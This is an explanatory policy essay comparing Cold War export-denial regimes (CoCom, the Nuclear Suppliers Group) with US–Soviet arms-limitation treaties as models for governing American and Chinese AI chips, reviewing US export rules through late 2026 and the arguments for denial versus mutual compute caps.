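# Supplier denial or mutual limits: two Cold War models for governing US–China AI compute

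## What supplier denial and mutual limits consist of

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the computing work those chips do. American companies lead in designing these chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China, its main rival in AI. AI policy researchers disagree about how the two countries should govern compute in the longer run. Much of the argument draws on two Cold War models, supplier denial and mutual limits.

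In supplier denial, the states that make a technology agree to withhold it from others, who need not consent. Western governments did this to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. In mutual limits, rivals each accept a ceiling on what they hold or do, and each verifies that the other complies. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range nuclear missiles this way in 1972.

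Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They write that some agreements aim to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon, while others let states produce the weapon but cap how many they may possess. Their example of an agreement on access is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most of the states that treaty restricts have signed it, but a group of suppliers can restrict a state without its signature.

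### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. An AI chip does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can carry out roughly a thousand trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. To supply it with data fast enough, Nvidia packages it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right next to the processor. A large training run links tens of thousands of such chips for weeks or months. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for its users, so a limit on chips restricts both training and use.

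Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. This unit weights each chip by its computing speed relative to one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

Few firms can design a competitive AI chip, and fewer can make one. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used outside China. AMD, Google and Amazon design others, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its most advanced processors. TSMC prints circuit patterns onto silicon with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced kind. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. American firms also dominate chip-design software and much of the manufacturing equipment.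 According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on what CoCom's history implies for today's controls, that dominance lets the United States restrict goods that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan export to China, as well as its own exports.

This supply chain is the main reason people think compute can be governed when data and algorithms cannot. Anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make another at almost no cost, and engineers who change jobs take the methods with them. Chips are physical objects that only one company can use at a time, and only a handful of factories make them. Officials can count chips, and a data centre that holds tens of thousands of them draws so much electricity that its owner would struggle to hide it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several of the strategies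 in that review treat the chip supply chain much as nuclear policy treats fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb.

The comparison makes chips look somewhat easier to govern than they are. Critics whom Hatz cites object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. An inspector can find a large data centre far more easily than learn what it is computing. A finished model is also a file, so anyone who copies it needs only enough chips to run it, not the chips used to train it. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time. Compute is the most governable ingredient of AI, but that does not mean that whoever governs compute governs AI.

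### Supplier denial: CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

CoCom began in 1949, the year the US Congress passed the Export Control Act. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, 17 in all by Galeev and Sastry's count in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. It never had a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods that no member would sell to the bloc without the others' approval. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could block an exception. Each member enforced the lists through its own licensing and customs offices. Galeev and Sastry note that only the United States also controlled the re-export of its goods by buyers in other countries.

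The lists covered weapons, nuclear items and, above all, "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. These included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery, power-generating equipment and, in the early years, typewriters. During the 1970s American officials shifted their attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. The Bucy Report, published by the Pentagon in 1976, argued that the real technology was this know-how rather than the machines it produced. The shift widened American controls considerably, because civilian and military goods depend on the same know-how.

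Neither the Soviet Union nor China had a seat or a vote on the Paris committees that restricted exports to them. Western governments embargoed China through ChinCom, a sister body to CoCom. Galeev and Sastry think the two bodies had different purposes. CoCom served a long competition with another superpower, while ChinCom imposed a stricter and more punitive embargo in response to China's role in the Korean War. They add that Chinese policy discussions of today's chip controls tend to refer back to ChinCom.

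The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also consists of governments that agree on what they will not sell. Like CoCom, it rests on no treaty, and its members apply its guidelines through their own national laws. The two otherwise have little in common. The NSG formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, and its seven founding members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. China joined in 2004. Cold War rivals therefore belonged to it as fellow suppliers, with a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

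Those guidelines set conditions on sales to states outside the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). A buyer of reactor fuel or enrichment equipment must promise peaceful use and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1992 the buyer has generally had to open all of its nuclear activities to inspection, not just the imported items. Suppliers still hold back the most sensitive technology, but a state that accepts the NSG's conditions can expect to buy most goods. CoCom's members granted exceptions, but they had no standing offer to supply states that accepted inspections.

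American chip controls resemble CoCom far more than the NSG. They single out China, which has no part in setting them. They are meant to preserve a military and technological lead over a rival of comparable rank by restricting goods that Chinese companies mostly want for commercial reasons. Like the later CoCom lists, they cover design software and manufacturing equipment as well as finished products. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the second Trump administration even negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing their companies' machines in Chinese factories. Washington can license a particular sale, as CoCom could approve an exception, but the decision remains the supplying country's, and a Chinese promise about how a chip will be used does not create a right to buy it.

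Washington has no equivalent of CoCom's committee. It has built its controls from unilateral rules and deals with one or a few governments at a time. It has also relied heavily on the power to regulate goods after they leave American hands, a practice that was peculiar to the United States in CoCom's day. Galeev and Sastry consider this a weakness, since CoCom at least brought the leading technological powers together regularly.

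Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarises, describes a version of the NSG for chips. Participating states would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and together restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. Access would then depend on accepting rules, much as it does in nuclear trade. Critics usually object that such clubs harden the division between states that have a technology and states that do not, and they have long said the same of the nuclear regime. Everything else about such a club probably depends on whether China could be a member or would be the target of its restrictions.

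CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and now has 42 participating states. It is much looser than CoCom and names no target. Its members keep a common list of sensitive goods and exchange information about their exports, but each decides alone whether to sell. China is not a member. Russia is a member and, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, has obstructed updates to the list. Because the arrangement works by consensus and includes Russia, it was never likely to be useful for denying chips to China, and the United States has acted outside it.

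### Mutual limits: SALT and START

Under mutual limits, each side keeps the technology and the two sides negotiate how much each may have. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later 100, for shooting down incoming missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles.

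The two sides had unequal limits. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists ceilings of 1,054 underground silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, the numbers each already had. For missiles on submarines, the caps were 710 launch tubes and 44 modern submarines for the United States, and 950 tubes and 62 submarines for the Soviet Union. The two countries started with 656 and 740 tubes and could add more only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers, so the real combined ceilings on silos and tubes were about 1,710 and 2,360. An overview by the Arms Control Association gives 1,764 and 2,568 because it adds the silo and tube caps together, but neither country could have reached those totals.

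Washington could accept the smaller figures partly because the agreement did not cover bombers, where the United States was ahead. The agreement also did not limit warheads. Both countries could fit several independently aimed warheads to each missile, and both did, so their arsenals grew more destructive while staying within the limits. A cap on AI compute would face the same difficulty. A limit on the number of chips would encourage each side to install faster ones, and a limit in H100-equivalents would require both governments to agree on how to convert other chips into that unit.

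SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set out to close some of these gaps. The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gives both countries the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and long-range air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from the start of 1981. Inside that total sit three smaller ones:

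- 1,320 for multiple-warhead missiles plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles;
- 1,200 for the multiple-warhead missiles alone;
- 820 for the multiple-warhead missiles based on land.

The treaty also capped the number of warheads per missile at ten for the one new type of ICBM it allowed and fourteen for submarine missiles. It counted launchers in storage or under repair along with those in service. The ceilings were equal, but the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 270 launchers and bombers, while the United States was below the limit and could have built more.

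SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments pledged to observe it. That lasted until May 1986, when, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would base its decisions on the Soviet threat rather than the treaty. Mutual limits therefore worked to some extent for several years without a ratified treaty.

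The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, moved from capping arsenals to reducing them. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* lists the limits for each side as 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on missiles. Accountable warheads were counted by agreed rules, under which a bomber equipped only with bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many it carried. The parties completed the reductions by the December 2001 deadline, and the treaty ran until December 2009.

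New START, in force from February 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The last limit guarded against breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A country with hundreds of empty launchers in reserve could fill them quickly. The treaty still had some odd counting rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead although it might carry 16 to 20, and warheads in storage did not count. All these treaties relied on each side watching the other by satellite, and the START treaties added inspections on the ground.

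New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, during the war in Ukraine, and in September 2025 offered to keep observing the central limits for a year after expiry. The Arms Control Association records no American response to the offer. Good Authority's *Good to Know* quotes Donald Trump as saying of the treaty, "if it expires, it expires… we'll do a better agreement." Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The six months passed without a new treaty, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), described the two countries as still living without arms control.

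On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits on arsenals, no steps toward any (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). So limits on nuclear arsenals, the best-known example of mutual limits, remain historical for now.

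China never took part in it. Beijing has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear reductions, on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the usual demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. That may signal some movement, but an omission from a speech is weak evidence. The same objection would apply to compute if China held much less of it than the United States. A common ceiling far above China's stock would then give it nothing, and a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance.

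### The two models side by side

Because CoCom and the NSG differ so much, the table gives each its own column.

| | Supplier denial: CoCom | Supplier denial: NSG | Mutual limits: SALT and START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The suppliers only | The suppliers; a buyer accepts conditions if it wants the goods | Both rivals |
| What it limits | Inputs: dual-use goods and know-how, as well as arms | Inputs: nuclear material, equipment and technology | Holdings: launchers and bombers, and under START also warheads |
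| What the parties check | Exports and, with difficulty, where the goods end up | The buyer's nuclear activities, through international inspectors | Each other's forces |
| Whom it binds | Exporters in member states | Exporters in member states, and buyers through the terms of sale | The two governments that signed |
| How it fails | A member sells anyway, smugglers divert the goods, or the target makes its own | An outside supplier sells, a buyer breaks its promise, or a state makes its own | One side cheats or leaves, both build what the treaty does not count, or the term runs out |

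Home production appears as a failure only in the two columns for supplier denial, because mutual limits presuppose that each side can make the weapons itself. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the year CoCom began. After that, no group of suppliers could withhold nuclear weapons from it, and Americans who wanted fewer Soviet missiles had to negotiate with the Soviet government.

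The Soviet Union also built its own computers, but CoCom kept restricting Western machines for four decades because the Soviet ones were worse and there were too few of them. The ability to make a technology evidently did not end denial by itself. China is somewhere between these two cases. Huawei already designs AI chips and Chinese factories already produce them, but how many and how good they are remains in doubt. Does a target's own production remove the basis for supplier denial, and if so, at what quantity and quality?

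## The case for continuing to deny China advanced chips

Supporters of American chip controls argue that China cannot make enough good AI chips, that each new generation of AI needs more computing than the last, and that the United States should exploit the resulting shortage for as long as it lasts. They rarely claim that China cannot make AI chips at all. The controls have changed often since 2022, and some of the arguments for them depend on the details of the rules.

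### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. A company needs a licence from BIS to sell a controlled item to China, and BIS has usually presumed that it would refuse licences for the most advanced chips. According to a later Federal Register notice, the original October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, transactions involving supercomputers and certain items used to make chips.

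Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, well above the threshold of 4,800. At first BIS restricted chips above that threshold only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. It also began to restrict chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance was high for their area of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips into a large one.

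Restricting finished chips would achieve little if China could easily make equivalents, so BIS also restricts chipmaking machines. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, calls this equipment the foundation of the policy. Five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In October 2023 BIS added more types of machine to the controls and extended the licence requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*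 added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which a competitive AI chip needs alongside its processor.

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control chips that a Taiwanese company makes and sells to a Chinese one, which American law would not normally reach. Because TSMC makes its processors with American machines and software, BIS treats them as subject to American rules even if they never enter the United States. If such a chip exceeds the performance threshold, TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China. The first Trump administration used this method in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire says the Biden administration used the same method to deny certain chips to all of China rather than every chip to one company. He thinks manufacturers cannot escape the rule by changing suppliers, because they cannot remove American technology from the advanced supply chain.

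### From the diffusion rule to the November 2026 rule

The controls mostly tightened until January 2025. In its last days that month, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights (the stored numbers) of some advanced AI models. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this diffusion rule, but it did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

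In the meantime it was unclear which parts of the diffusion rule still applied. The rule had absorbed a November 2023 requirement that companies with Chinese parents get a licence wherever they were located. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said that Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore had apparently spent months buying servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's generation of chips after the H200. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had stayed in force throughout. But it let data centres that might have received unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*.

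Policy on direct sales to China also changed direction. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with too little processing power to reach the thresholds but with fast memory. When a trained model generates an answer, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 runs models better than its processing power suggests. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. In December it agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Lawfare describes the reversals as a departure from the long-standing American position that national-security controls are not negotiable.

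Since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States receive for use there. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Few H200s seem to have reached China this way. Feith said China had received none by April, possibly because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese labs to rely on Huawei. In July Forkast relayed a Reuters report that two Chinese companies had obtained clearance to buy them. But Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling them.

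The rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers rented chips. Until then, McGuire noted, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could have legally trained a model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, far fewer than a large training run uses. Linked data centres count as one, and an operator who starts serving Chinese customers later also needs a licence. Operators who already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain one.

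The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer is not for a restricted AI chip. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. The licence requirement covers exports and transfers abroad, so it probably does not apply to Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States.

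Congress is close to writing some of these restrictions into law. As of 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just given the last approval they needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not signalled support before. None of the three is law yet. In Faisal's account, they would do the following:

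- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

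### The argument for denial

Most of the argument comes from four people. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms before he turned to technology policy. David Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. McGuire and Feith mainly argue that denial works, while Dodge and Hochberg mainly argue that arms control would not. Together their case has five premises:

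1. Computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and increasingly so.
2. The United States and its allies can keep much of it from China for years.
3. A large American lead is safer than managing AI jointly with Beijing.
4. Governments cannot count and cap AI as they counted and capped missiles.
5. Beijing would cheat on a cap, and arms control fails between states with opposed aims anyway.

### Whether computing power decides who leads

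Feith calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" in the AI race. The officials who designed the 2022 controls expected the "scaling laws" to hold, so that AI models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. McGuire thought this was a strong possibility, not a certainty, but judged the policy worthwhile either way. He reasons that if each generation of models needs more chips than the last, a country with a limited supply falls further behind every year. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 therefore did not surprise him, because a good model still took relatively few chips at that point. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it more.

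The best evidence against the controls is how little Chinese labs have fallen behind. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, put the gap at three to six months, more than three years after the controls began. He added that companies and armies take so long to put a new model to use that a lead of a few months may not matter much. Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means questioning an American model at length and training their own on its answers. McGuire concedes that distillation lets China benefit from American progress.

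McGuire replies that the gap would be even smaller without the controls. Executives at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say that a shortage of chips holds them back, and he expects the American lead to grow with the demand for computing. If it reached 18 to 24 months, he says, faster Chinese adoption could no longer make up for it. The executives' complaints are good evidence that chips are scarce, but much weaker evidence that the scarcity will produce a lead of that size. Whether McGuire's forecast for 2027 and 2028 proves accurate will be a better test.

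### Whether the United States can keep withholding it

Using assumptions generous to Huawei, McGuire estimates that the company will produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith points to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips, as the clearest success. He thinks American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making leading-edge chips at scale.

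Critics say that the controls leak and that they push China to become self-sufficient. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China. Feith himself cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025. Both he and McGuire treat the leaks as a reason for stricter enforcement. On self-sufficiency, Feith replies that Beijing was already pursuing it, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. He thinks selling China more chips and machines would subsidise the effort. His examples show that China can want its own industry without an embargo, but they don't rule out that an embargo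 adds to the pressure. If Beijing did turn down H200s to help Huawei, years of controls are one plausible reason.

China can also retaliate against denial. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which closed an easy way around the list. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Feith wants Congress to write the main controls into law. That would make them harder for a president to trade away, though China could still restrict rare earth exports.

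Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that independent estimates of how long the chokepoints will last range from five to ten years, and that good policy could make them last ten. The works they cite date from 2022 to 2024, and one is about the theft of AI models rather than chipmaking. Counting from October 2022, the chokepoints would end between 2027 and 2032, so even on their figures denial gives only a temporary advantage.

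### Whether a large lead is safer than joint management

McGuire says the Biden administration considered working with China and rejected the idea. Joint management of the technology would, in his words, be "profoundly more risky" than a world with a significant American advantage. He says the administration chose this course because it believed it could get and keep that advantage and did not believe China would cooperate in good faith. Chinese officials, he says, see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War. American officials also saw China working against them in cyberspace and intelligence operations. They thought a partnership would have ended with the United States giving away its technology and then losing.

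Mallaby objects that China and the United States both have reason to fear terrorists or rogue states with powerful AI, and that Washington might have recruited Beijing to help keep it from them. He argues that Washington could hardly expect that help after it named China as the adversary and cut off its chips. He had recently visited Chinese companies and academics and found a lively debate about keeping AI under human control.

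McGuire replies that the two countries can cooperate on such dangers while competing hard. No government wants an AI model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to produce, so China has its own reasons to prevent it and does not need advanced chips as a reward. Dodge and Hochberg think sharing would itself do harm. They cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. McGuire's argument is persuasive where both countries face the same danger, but less so where the danger comes from the race itself, for instance if each side skips safety work to stay ahead, because trying to maximise one's lead gives the rival more reason to hurry.

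### Whether governments can count and cap AI

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. An inspector can count missiles in their silos, but the same AI model, they write, can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without changing the inventory. The two countries compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspections and ceilings would work for none of these. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote this part of the article from a conversation with one of them.

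One difficulty is that denial also involves counting. The November rule sets a ceiling on computing power, so officials have to work out how much each data centre provides to Chinese companies. The Chip Security Act would track individual chips across borders. If Washington can do this to enforce its own rules, it could plausibly do something similar under a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that hardware is the most visible part of AI but argue that enforcement is poor even there. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through the cloud. Poor enforcement weakens the case for denial as well as the case for mutual limits, though perhaps by less. The United States would keep most of its lead if smugglers got some chips past American customs, but it could lose that lead if China hid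 a large data centre while the United States obeyed a cap. How much that matters depends on how high the cap is and how much the hidden computing could add.

### Whether Beijing would cheat, and whether arms control must fail

Dodge and Hochberg base the charge of cheating on a difference between political systems. They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They expect Beijing to favour limits on AI both for that reason and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. McGuire, by contrast, expects Beijing to be unreceptive to arms control. The two views are compatible if China likes broad international frameworks, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed in 2025, but dislikes limits that the United States could check. In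 that case, evidence that China would accept intrusive inspections would count against both views.

Arms control does not usually depend on trusting the other side. START I relied on satellites and inspectors, and the United States and Russia made the required cuts on time. Dodge and Hochberg respond that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its forces after the First World War, but lacked the will to act. They also cite a long record of Soviet and Russian violations, and argue that a cheater learns about a forbidden technology while the side that complies does not.

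Export controls also need political will. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) relays CNN reporting that in November 2026 the treasury secretary challenged the commerce secretary over his reluctance to designate Megaspeed a potential security threat. American officials suspected the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Donald Trump defended the delay, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". McGuire called the new rule the "first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in a year and a half.

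The most general claim comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that states compete in weapons because their political aims conflict, so limiting the weapons does not remove the cause. This makes arms control paradoxical, in his view, because states that might go to war need it most and are least able to agree on it, and once their relations are good enough for serious limits, they no longer need them. Dodge and Hochberg think this applies to AI even more strongly than to missiles, because a government that limited AI for military reasons would also limit its economy.

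Gray's thesis fits SALT and START, the obvious counterexamples, better than one might expect. SALT I did not stop the growth in warheads. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, when the conflict behind the arms race was nearly over. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to reconcile with the thesis. It kept both countries to a small number of interceptors from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, including during some of the worst years of the Cold War. A defender of Gray could say that neither side badly wanted more interceptors, but dismissing every limit that holds as unimportant would mean that no treaty could count against the thesis.

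McGuire does not go as far as Gray. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union, though opposed on many fronts, cooperated quietly on permissive action links, coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. He hopes for similar cooperation with China on AI, but would keep denying China advanced chips in the meantime.

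## The case for mutual limits on compute

Supporters of mutual limits agree with supporters of denial that chips matter and that few factories can make good ones, but they disagree about how to use that opportunity. They argue that export controls may delay China but give Washington no say over the compute China produces for itself. They also argue that a lead does not protect Americans if somebody in either country loses control of a very capable AI system. A limit that binds both governments could reduce that danger and stay in force after China no longer needs foreign chips.

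Supporters of mutual limits on compute have different reasons for wanting them. The most detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Arms-control specialists worry about weapons and escalation. Some critics of the chip controls mainly want to avoid a conflict with China.

### What a lead does not protect against

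By Dodge and Hochberg's own figures, the chokepoints in the chip supply chain will end between 2027 and 2032. If Washington relies on denial alone until then, it will have no agreed right to find out what Chinese data centres are training. Beijing has also started refusing chips that Washington is willing to sell. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year* that American officials cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. Washington gains little influence by withholding chips from a government that turns them away, although Beijing could change its mind if Huawei's chips disappoint.

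The MIRI researchers care less about who is ahead, because they think superintelligence would threaten everyone whichever country built it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think developers are not on track to make it safe. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those figures are opinions rather than measurements, but a government could be alarmed by them even if it thought them imprecise.

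Supporters of denial can answer that a larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but this holds only if the leader uses the time that way, and even then it may not be enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that develop AI in parallel. In the model, two kinds of domestic safety rule lowered the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raised the risk for the world, because both slowed the leader late in development and let a racing follower catch up when the systems were already very capable.

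Pursuing a lead may itself also be dangerous. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay from about mid-2025, describes how each government might consider attacking the other's data centres if it thought its rival was about to build AI of human level or beyond. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, because American companies depend on TSMC's chips. The essay's author had earlier concluded, with the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin, that nobody can win an AI arms race between the two countries, though many people are already losing from it. The author also argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China's government and companies.

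The attack scenarios are speculative, and the essay makes a much stronger case for talks with China than for a cap. Its author blames the present rivalry on the idea of compute governance itself, arguing that researchers first proposed restricting compute to prevent misuse by anyone and that American officials then used the idea against China. A reader who accepts that history might also distrust a compute treaty.

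### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

The reasoning behind mutual limits goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. As Gan recounts, they defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. They gave it three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament was not one of these aims, so a measure that left both arsenals intact could still count as arms control if it made a surprise attack less tempting.

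Mutual limits work because war is not zero-sum. Two governments that oppose each other on almost everything can both lose from a war that neither wanted, so both can gain by making it less likely. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) take this point from Schelling and apply it to AI in weapons and military command.

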